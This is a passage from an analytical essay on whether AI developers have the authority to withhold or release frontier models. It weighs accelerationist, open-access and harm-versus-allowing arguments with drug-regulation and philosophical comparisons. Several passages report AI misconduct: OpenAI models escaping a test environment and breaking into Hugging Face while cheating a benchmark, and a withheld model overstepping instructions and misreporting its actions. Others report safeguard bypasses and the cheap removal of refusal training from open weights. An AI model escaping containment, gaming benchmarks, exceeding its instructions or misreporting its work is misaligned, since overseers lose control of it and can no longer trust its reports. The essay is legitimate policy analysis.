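Sacks and Huang also accepted that a company may hold back its own model. Sacks told Anthropic to go ahead, and called it "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. According to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, Huang said that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasted his September remarks with his advice a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. His estimate of the danger may have changed, but the two pieces of advice are compatible,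 because a lab can slow itself down without asking others to do the same. On this evidence, two of the most prominent opponents of a slowdown objected to a company trying to slow everyone else, but did not think it needs special authority to withhold its own model.

The older moral argument did reappear that autumn, in a less prominent place, the forum LessWrong. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on November 30, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) wrote that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The line reverses the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The writer accepted that AI carries a moderate risk of catastrophe but thought that never developing superintelligence would be worse.

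### The argument as premises

Anyone who wants to use this argument against a company such as Anthropic needs something more explicit than the manifesto. It might run as follows:

1. Advanced AI will bring large benefits soon, including cures and higher incomes.
2. If a developer delays a model, some identifiable people will die or stay poor who would otherwise have been helped.
3. Those people did not consent to the delay.
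4. Developers who are too cautious escape blame, because the victims of caution are invisible.
5. Withholding is therefore often a worse decision than release, and developers will choose it too often.

Neither the people denied a withheld system nor the possible victims of a release consented to the decision, so the lack of consent doesn't make withholding worse. It supports only the mirror argument, that both decisions need the same authority. To establish that withholding is worse, accelerationists have to show that the benefits lost through delay are larger than the harms avoided, or that something biases developers toward caution.

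Describing the victims as both identifiable and invisible also creates some tension, but the case of Amodei's father shows how they can be both. When he died, nobody could have blamed a particular person for the lack of a cure. A few years later, anyone could look back and see who had died just too early. Victims can be identified this way only once the cure exists, so we can only guess who the victims of a model that nobody built would be.

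### Why caution is easy to get away with

Accelerationists usually explain the bias toward caution with the example of drug approval. The economists Milton and Rose Friedman described this bias in *Free to Choose* (1980). If an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that kills people, newspapers will print the victims' names and probably the official's too. If he delays a drug that would have saved just as many, the patients die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a drug was awaiting approval. He therefore has good reason to ask for one more study.

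The thalidomide case shows how strongly the public rewards this kind of caution. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative in 1960 and 1961 because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children in other countries, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. She deserved it, but a reviewer who approved a good heart drug six months sooner would be unlikely to get one.

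Economists have tried to estimate the harm from such delays. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law that let the agency charge drug companies fees, use the money to hire more reviewers, and commit to deadlines. They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the law, and used sales data to value this earlier access at $14 billion to $31 billion for patients and manufacturers combined. At $100,000 per year of life, that is equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years. They compared this with the harm from drugs that companies submitted in the same period and later withdrew for safety reasons, which was about 56,000 years of life even on what they called an extreme upper bound.

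If those figures are right, the agency was much too slow. But they are based on what buyers paid, so a heavily advertised drug that works no better than its rival counts as a health gain. The upper bound also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found evidence that the deadlines did harm. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive serious warnings. FDA officials disputed the data. Neither paper shows that faster review is always better, though Philipson and colleagues make a good case that delay can do harm on the same scale as haste.

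The law they studied also got most of its speed from hiring more people, without formally lowering the standard of evidence. An AI developer can sometimes shorten a model's wait in the same way, by paying for more testers. Accelerationists and their opponents could both support that.

The analogy is weaker on motives. An FDA official earns nothing when a drug goes on sale, but a developer that withholds a model gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival. The developer also has reason to fear blame if it releases the model. Journalists would certainly name Anthropic if a criminal used a public version of Mythos Preview to shut down a hospital, but they probably wouldn't if an ordinary attack succeeded because the hospital's technicians lacked the model. The drug literature can't show whether this fear of blame is stronger than the commercial pressure to release.

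Product liability strengthens this bias. Sacks wrote that developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on liability than on an approval regime. But courts don't generally make a company pay for injuries that its unreleased product might have prevented. An accelerationist who relies on liability to regulate AI has therefore chosen a system that penalizes companies for harmful releases but not for harmful delays, which is what the Friedmans disliked about the FDA.

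The victims of caution are sometimes visible. In October 1988, about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew which drugs they wanted and who was delaying them. The users who complained about Fable 5's biology filters were in a similar position, since people can protest about a model they know exists. The premise that the victims are invisible applies best to models that a company never announces or never builds.

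### How much depends on the model that is withheld

Even people who take pacing seriously accept that delay has downsides. In August 2026 the newsletter Noahpinion discussed an open letter asking for the ability to pace automated AI research, and warned that slowing progress "should not be taken lightly" because it could mean losing cures and abundance. It is harder to judge how much of that loss to attribute to withholding one model.

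Suppose a model would eventually lead to treatments that prevent n deaths a day, and its developer delays it by d days. If s is the share of the delay that reaches patients, the delay leads to n × d × s deaths that the treatments would have prevented. Cancer kills roughly 27,000 people a day worldwide. If the treatments would prevent a tenth of those deaths, n is 2,700, and a six-week delay leads to about 113,000 deaths when s is 1. Accelerationists find even short delays shocking because the toll could be this high.

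But s may be much smaller than 1. If researchers can do nearly the same work with a rival's model, the treatments might arrive only two days late instead of forty-two, and deaths from the delay would fall to about 5,400. They would fall to zero if a later stage of development already had a long enough backlog, for example because laboratories had more promising compounds than they could test. The manifesto in effect assumes that s is 1. That would be reasonable if AI progress stopped everywhere, but it is far too high for most decisions by a single company.

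Lengthy drug development doesn't by itself make s small. If a drug needs eight years of trials and is discovered six weeks late, every patient gets it six weeks late, unless it would have waited in a queue anyway. Accelerationists are right about this, and it is a mistake to dismiss short delays because medicine is already slow.

Amodei has argued that slow adoption accounts for most of the delay in people benefiting from AI. He said in September that businesses had captured only 5 to 10 percent of the value they could get even if models stopped improving, according to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). He was defending his own proposal, and the figure concerns businesses rather than patients. But if the figure is roughly right, much of the benefit people are missing is available from models they can already buy, and withholding the next model for a few weeks would not deprive them of it.

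The evidence of benefits so far depends heavily on the field. In cybersecurity, the benefits are real, come quickly and depend on a particular model. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find serious flaws within weeks, while organizations outside the program could not use it to check their own systems. Waiting for the next model would not help any that needed it immediately.

There is less to measure in medicine. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that these drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, close to the historical average, though very few drugs had got that far. Most of the drugs came from specialized tools, not general frontier models. The figures also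 predate the models that developers withheld in 2026, and a drug designed with one of those would still need years of trials.

The medical argument applies most directly to filters on requests, such as the one that keeps professional drug developers from using Fable 5 for work that might lead to cures. Anthropic's verification program gives some of them a way around the filter, and the rest can use a weaker model or go to a competitor. Still, an accelerationist who wants to help patients would do better to ask for quick verification of biologists than to attack every delay in training.

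The length of the proposed delays matters too. On November 30 Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay pretraining its own next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, noted that Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible, and thought that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. An accelerationist has a far stronger complaint against Lifland's plan than against Amodei's, because the slowdown would be much longer and, with an international agreement behind it, would leave patients with few substitutes.

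Accelerationists also have to be consistent about how powerful they expect AI to be. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay from August 2026, observes that opponents of the pacing letter expect progress that is fast by historical standards but not extremely fast. If they are right, a delay would harm patients less than Andreessen thought, because the cures are further off. If AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, it could also do a great deal of harm, and Huang's estimate of zero would be hard to believe. Amodei is consistent on this point, since he expects both the benefits and the dangers to be large.

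### Is a delay like a killing?

Murder normally requires an intention to kill, and no developer delays a model intending cancer patients to die. A more careful accelerationist would say only that the delay causes their deaths. Whether that is fair depends partly on who does the delaying. A developer that withholds its own model is like a strong swimmer who stays on the beach and fails to save a drowning stranger. Blocking another developer's release is closer to killing, like holding back a lifeguard who is trying to reach her.

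Andreessen wrote about AI that was "prevented from existing", which suggests someone holding a lifeguard back from a rescue. A regulator that bans a model, or an agreement that stops a willing company from building one, might fit that description. Anthropic, when it withholds its own model, looks more like a swimmer who doesn't attempt the rescue. People may blame the swimmer severely, especially if the water was shallow, but few would call him a murderer.

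Accelerationists can make this argument without calling delay murder. They need only say that a death from delay counts as much as a death from a release. But then the deaths a release might cause must also be counted, and the manifesto leaves them out. With both included, the answer depends on the odds. Under some assumptions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculations of when to deploy superintelligence favor a long delay.

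A calculation of that kind would show only whether withholding was justified, not whether Anthropic had the right to decide. If Anthropic's caution really did lead to 113,000 deaths, that would be a terrible mistake, but a body with every right to decide could have made it too. Andreessen's complaint about unaccountable experts does concern the right to decide, but releasing everything wouldn't resolve it, because the same executives would still decide when a model was finished and what to charge for it.

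### Slower progress as the faster route

Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology, accepts the accelerationists' goal but disputes their method. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slower progress would bring AI's benefits sooner: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a military saying which means that hurried movements usually have to be repeated.

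If Rao is right, there is mostly no trade-off between speed and safety, and an accelerationist should want some models held back. *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (July 2026) suggests one way this could happen. The essay divides the AI industry into layers, some of which change within days and others over decades, and describes how Soviet planners tried to ignore the constraints of culture and nature. They also made commerce and art keep to the pace of five-year plans, and ended up with neither support nor innovation. The example therefore counts against holding back fast layers as well as ignoring slow ones.

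Gene therapy is a closer example. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials, and much of the field lost money and confidence. The agency did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Some of that delay happened because the early techniques didn't work well. An accelerationist can also say the public overreacted to one death. That may be true, but a developer can't choose how the public will react, so it has to plan for the reaction.

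The government order that interrupted access to Fable 5 suggests a similar lesson on a smaller scale. Another week of testing before the release might have spared customers an interruption of almost three weeks, though nobody outside the Commerce Department can be sure that it would have been enough.

The LessWrong writer predicts the opposite outcome from a slowdown. The writer argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run and that investors frighten easily. A pause would therefore probably end in an AI winter, a long period in which money and interest drain away. Progress would then depend on the gradual improvement of computer chips, and Rao's smooth path would bring no real progress for years.

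This could well be true of a long pause, but investors took the news of a short one calmly. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delay in pretraining.

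## The open-access view that restriction concentrates power

Unlike accelerationists, who care mainly about how fast AI progresses, advocates of open access care more about who controls it. They object when a few companies decide who may use the best models. Most want developers to publish open weights, though some would settle for other kinds of wider access.

Someone can hold this view and still want progress to slow down. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), for example, the LessWrong user danielms, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, calls for an outside authority to stop frontier development. The post argues that this doesn't require banning open weights, because current open models are not about to start improving themselves. An accelerationist would reject that plan but might be happy with a single company that advanced quickly and chose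 its own customers.

### Ng and Konwinski on needing a company's permission

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, published *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) in June, just after a US government order took Fable 5 offline. He thought the order and Anthropic's restrictions on the model both showed how easily customers can lose something they have built on.

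The limits on hacking and bioweapons seemed justified to Ng, but Fable 5's limits on AI research did not, because they hindered Anthropic's potential competitors. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding its customers to write rival software with its tools. He also expected restrictions to encourage people to look elsewhere. When the United States limited China's access to chips, China tried much harder to make its own, and Ng thought that governments watching the Fable 5 shutdown would likewise invest in alternatives such as open models. He admitted that these efforts might fail because frontier models are hard to train.

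Ng's Microsoft comparison combines two complaints, that Anthropic's rule was self-serving and that Anthropic had the power to make it. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, separates them in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He writes that the problem with the same limits on AI research was that Anthropic's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that they made a bad decision. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he thinks many of the people running frontier companies are thoughtful. But like Pettit, he doesn't think their good intentions settle the matter.

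Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier". A new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, so a university researcher who wants to work on one needs a company's consent or a job there. He thinks this makes AI more dangerous as well as less free, because medicine and aviation became safer when outsiders could look for mistakes.

He wants public and philanthropic money to pay for a research commons with enough computing power for scientists from many institutions to work at the frontier, but he doesn't ask for openness regardless of the consequences. His model is the early internet, whose open protocols let people build new services without a telephone company's permission. The comparison is weaker on cost, since anyone can copy a protocol for free, but somebody has to pay for each new frontier model. A commons would also have to ration its computers, so researchers would still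 need permission, though from a body with no rival product to protect.

### The evidence for four benefits of open weights

Advocates usually claim that open weights bring independent checking, local control, adaptation to neglected languages and fields, and competition. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter it signed with 24 other organizations, makes much of this case. Google and OpenAI also signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so it has a commercial reason to want more open models.

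The evidence is clearest for independent checking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports testing the hacking skills of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using the developers' services. Neither developer could have refused the test or quietly substituted another version. By contrast, a company that hosts its model can withdraw testers' access, and *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers often can't verify that customers get the same model they tested.

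However, outsiders can't fully check a model from its weights alone. Without the training data, they can't tell how the developer produced the model's behavior. They may not even know whether that data included the test questions, a problem that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) raised in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

An organization such as a hospital benefits from local control because it can run a downloaded model on its own machines, keep patient records there, and not worry that a company or government will switch the model off. The June shutdown would not have affected it. But the hospital needs machines that can handle the model. GLM-5.3, a newer model from the company behind GLM-5.2, has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each. If the hospital rents a server to run it, it depends on a cloud company instead, though it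 can usually choose among several.

Researchers built NorMistral, a Norwegian model, on open weights from the French company Mistral, which shows that people can adapt open models to smaller languages. Large hosted models may handle Norwegian well too, so it's hard to say how much speakers have gained. Tan and colleagues list several other European efforts, but add that these efforts split public computing resources too finely for any of them to create a frontier model. As an example from neglected fields, Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who simulate human behavior, including toxic speech that most hosted models would suppress. The biologists whom Fable 5 turned away could use an open model for similar reasons.

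There is good evidence of competition on price. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. BetaKit reports that the share of American companies' tokens going to cheaper Chinese models rose sharply in 2026. Companies that use these models give up some quality. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article from October, says that the top eight models on one ranking were all closed and that open models trailed by a few months.

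These benefits also depend on a small number of suppliers. Tan and colleagues note that companies such as Meta can stop publishing weights at any time, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. People can keep the models they have already downloaded, but their access to future open models depends on other people's decisions.

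### The marginal-risk test, then and now

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to judge whether open weights make a particular kind of misuse worse. An analyst using their test has to:

1. name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources;
2. estimate how large the risk already is without open models;
3. describe the existing defenses;
4. show how much risk open models add to that;
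5. ask how easily new defenses could deal with the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In two assessments of their own, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk in fake sexual images of real people, because the models ran on ordinary phones and had already been used to harm people. The test was therefore not simply a defense of openness. They also warned that the test alone can't settle whether to release a model, since it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding.

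The favorable result on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They still have better access, but their advantage has shrunk. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities on par with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In its full assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

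A defender of GLM-5.2 could therefore say in June 2026 that companies were already selling models with similar skills. Those models came with safeguards, though, while AISI's testers met almost no resistance from the open models. The release mainly added similar capability without a company watching how people used it.

GLM-5.3, whose developer, Z.ai, published the weights in August 2026, has more trouble with the test. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. This was close to the ability that Anthropic had kept from the public in April.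 Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to find GLM-5.3 alarming, but CAISI also rated it the most cyber-capable open model.

Blanco also reports a reply from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted in early October that after more than a month, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is fairly weak evidence against an immediate disaster, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and Z.ai has no records of what people do with copies on their own machines.

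The result also depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 adds much more risk when measured against a closely monitored hosted model than when measured against the previous month's best open model. If each new open model raises the risk by 5 percent over the last one, every release looks harmless, but ten releases raise it by 63 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation.

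Most open models in 2026 probably still pass the test, because they are well behind the frontier or have no especially dangerous skills. The few with near-frontier hacking skills probably fail it when they are released. A later model with the same skills might pass, but only because another developer had already taken the risk of releasing one.

### Released weights can't be recalled

A company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, ban customers, correct faults and take the model down. Anthropic, for example, kept adjusting Fable 5's filters after launch. If it had published the weights, it could have offered these changes only as optional updates, which criminals would have had no reason to install.

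Safety training gives little protection once the weights are public. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights and some skill can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that did this to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. One person can then upload the altered model for everyone else, so its users need no skill. People have also removed safeguards from hosted models through a company's own customization service, but in that case the company can detect the attempt and close the account.

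Some protections last longer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends leaving hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never acquired. A user can still give the model the missing documents, though.

Amodei made the argument about recall in July on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the mandatory testing he had called for in June to cover capable open models as well as closed ones. He was unconvinced that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly weaponize a virus that would take defenders years to counter.

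Closing a model does not by itself make it safe. That same month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia said, correctly, that the risks of misuse were not unique to open systems. But this doesn't answer Amodei's point, because a company can switch off a hosted model after an accident, while nobody can switch off every downloaded copy.

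Ng and Amodei are describing the same ability to shut off access to a model. It lets Anthropic stop a criminal, and it also let the US government take Fable 5 away from people who had done nothing wrong. It would be very hard to build a model that the right people can always shut off without giving the wrong people the same ability.

### Publishing weights is a private decision too

Z.ai was fairly careful with GLM-5.3. It first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Even so, a hospital in Ohio had no more say in Z.ai's decision to publish the weights than in Anthropic's choice of partners for Glasswing.

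The legitimacy objection therefore applies to open release as well. One of its premises is that the people exposed to a risk can't overturn the developer's decision, and nobody can overturn a decision to release open weights. Even if Z.ai regretted releasing GLM-5.3, or a court ordered it to stop distributing the model, existing copies would keep working. Konwinski's complaint that a company assumed the decision was its own to make applies to Z.ai at least as much as to Anthropic.

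An advocate of open access can reply that Z.ai gave up power while Anthropic kept it. A developer that has published its weights can't threaten to cut anyone off, so in Pettit's terms the model's users are free of one possible master. This is a good reason to prefer open release, but it concerns only users. The developer has also made a permanent decision for everybody else. The people whom an attacker might target have gained no control over anyone, and they are now exposed to strangers whom no company can ban.

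### Tiered access

Several proposals try to keep some benefits of openness without publishing the most dangerous models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, for example, reject a simple choice between open and closed. Toh and Jain give fairly specific terms, with three tiers named for what people would use them for:

| Tier | Capability | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
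| Learning | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger models | Open or restricted |
| Frontier | At or near the frontier | Vetted organizations, with records of use | Not public |

A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating would decide the tier. A small, cheap model that was very good at designing viruses would therefore go in the frontier tier, even if it was otherwise harmless.

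Toh and Jain want an independent evaluator, such as a national AI safety institute, to define the tiers instead of leaving this to developers. In the mathematical version of their proposal, the regulating body also sets the level of risk that people should tolerate. Companies now make that value judgment themselves when they choose a safety threshold, so the proposal addresses the legitimacy objection more directly than a developer-run partner program does.

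The proposal leaves frontier capability in fewer hands, a drawback that open-access advocates will notice. Toh and Jain admit this, and they also admit that weights leak and some developers will publish regardless. Konwinski's university researcher would still need permission to work at the frontier. But a refusal from a public body with published criteria would be easier to accept than one from a competitor, especially if the body had to give reasons and hear appeals.

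Z.ai's only restriction on GLM-5.3 was an access tier that expired after two weeks. This burdens users very little but gives defenders hardly any time to repair their software. Z.ai also helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, under which open models need stricter limits than closed ones. Developers following it should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

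### A duty to publish small versions

Another compromise would let companies keep their frontier models closed but make them publish smaller versions. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, propose that for each frontier model a company releases, it also publish a model with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. The company would train the small model on the same data and publish it under a permissive license one to three months after deploying the larger one. It would first have to check that the small model didn't enable misuse. Regulators could fine companies that didn't comply or suspend their future releases.

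Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost at $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, or about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget. That looks far too low for a model that has to learn from the same data as a frontier model. They allow 5,700 hours of chip time for the initial training, while Meta reported using 1.3 million hours for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024. At the same hourly price, that much time would cost about $16 million. A company that spends billions on a frontier model could still afford the proposal at that price.

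The proposal's usefulness depends on whether discoveries about a small model also apply to a large one. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden harmful behavior in a model with half a billion parameters and found a change to its internal activity that almost eliminated the behavior. They then transferred that change to models three and six times as large, where it cut the behavior from nearly 100 percent of trials to under 5 percent. This is encouraging, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its public version. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviors may appear only in large models. If Mythos Preview's hacking skills were among them, outsiders studying a small version might never have found them.

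Small versions would help most with independent checking and somewhat with adaptation to neglected languages. They would do little to reduce dependence on a few suppliers, because the proposal deliberately makes them too weak to compete with the originals. A business that lost access to Fable 5 would get a poor replacement. The duty also begins only when a company deploys its frontier model, so a company could avoid it by using the model only internally.

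## The view that holding back needs less authority than releasing

On September 29, 2026, the day after OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Andrea Baronchelli said he found the debate over the decision peculiar. Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car when it knows the brakes sometimes fail, "so why should the standard be different for an AI agent?" Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that tests of honesty were among those the model failed.

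Baronchelli was defending OpenAI's judgment rather than its authority, but his comparison also suggests why a company might need less authority to withhold than to release. Selling the car puts pedestrians in a danger they would not face if the carmaker left it in the factory. People who reason this way reject the first step of the mirror argument, because they don't think a company that withholds a benefit has done anything to the people who miss it. Their reasoning also applies to minor harms. A company would need some excuse for selling cars that splashed mud on pedestrians, but it would not need one for selling no cars.

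### Where the comparison with brakes holds

The comparison to a car with bad brakes suits GPT-6.1 Astra better than most withheld models, because the fault was in the product. A careful customer can't do much about an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did, just as a careful driver can't do much about brakes that fail. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic mainly worried about attackers using a model that worked as intended, so lockpicks are a closer comparison. Most people think a shop may sell lockpicks under some conditions, but few think so about cars with bad brakes.

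Even for GPT-6.1, Baronchelli's comparison makes the decision look easier than it was. Endörfer (2025) points out in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the brakes on any car might malfunction on the way to work. People accept that risk because it is small, so a carmaker has to ask how often the brakes may fail. The comparison is apt if the model would have overstepped its instructions once in ten tasks, but if it would have done so once in ten million, it might have been safer than a tired employee. Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

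Governments set standards for brakes, and manufacturers can't sell cars that don't meet them. There is no agreed equivalent for frontier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates meaningfully to harm as an unsolved question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0 percent for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate, and 0 percent for justifying any departure from other industries' norms.

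Even people who accept the comparison can object that OpenAI wrote the standard it applied. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies were willing to stop a release, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

The carmaker's customers can also buy another car, just as OpenAI's customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. The decision to hold back a vehicle with doubtful brakes would have been much harder if it had been a town's only ambulance.

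### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers have long debated the difference between harming people and letting harm happen to them. Philippa Foot (1967) wrote in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* that there is surely something wrong with most of us for allowing people in poor countries to starve, but that it would be nonsense to see no moral difference between this and sending them poisoned food.

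Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. In one of her examples, a doctor has enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. The doctor may give it to the five, because he is only choosing whom to help. But he may not kill someone to make a serum that would save several patients, because he would be injuring one person to help others.

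A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model is closer to the doctor with the serum. Releasing the model may injure some people in order to help others, while withholding it only fails to help. Foot thought negative duties generally weigh more than positive ones. Even the strictest duty to help doesn't change this, since a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children.

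Warren Quinn gave a reason for this ranking in 1989, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Quinn argued that if other people could rightly injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his own body, which would seem "to belong to the human community".

Quinn's reason is about who has a say, so it bears directly on legitimacy. When a company considers releasing a model, a hospital's patients want a say over what happens to them. When it withholds the model, the hospital's technicians want a say over what the company does with its own work, which is a weaker claim. This strongly supports the view that a dangerous release needs authority. It gives only weak support to the view that withholding needs none, because a corporation has no body and would still belong to its shareholders if the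 public had some influence over one of its models.

Releasing a model also probably doesn't always count as doing harm. Foot described a kind of allowing, which she called enabling, in which someone removes an obstacle, such as by opening a door so that an animal gets out. When a criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital, the developer's part looks more like enabling the attack than carrying it out. If enabling is just a way of allowing harm, much of the asymmetry between withholding and releasing disappears for models whose main danger is misuse.

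Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a separate category. They argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. This seems more plausible, since few people would regard a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting threats as a mere bystander. On their view, Anthropic would still have needed more justification to release Mythos Preview than to withhold it, but the difference would be smaller than for a car with bad brakes.

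GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case, because the model itself would have done the damage. Quinn thought a person can do harm through an object that acts for him. In his example, a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's account to finish a task resembles the train. It is less clear whether the agent acts for OpenAI or for the customer who gave it the task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiona Woollard has argued that the answer for designers and users of machines depends partly on conventions that society has yet to establish.

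### Risk, consent and public authority

Most people exposed to a dangerous release will never come to any harm, so the view also needs a principle about risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Häggström thought that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked very few people, if any, before deciding whether to risk their lives by releasing GPT-5.

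A rule that required everyone's consent would forbid nearly everything. Hansson (2004) pointed out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that under such a rule you could veto my driving through your town, and I could veto your coal fire, until we had created "a society of stalemates". Häggström accepts that individual vetoes are unworkable and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it.

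David McCarthy (1997) proposed a less demanding rule in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. He argued that we each have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, but that enough good can outweigh this right. He measured the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of a 100-unit harm is as heavy a burden as a 10 percent chance of a 10-unit harm. The heavier the burden, the more good the risky act must do to be permissible. An ordinary drive does enough good, but in normal circumstances no amount of good would permit exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

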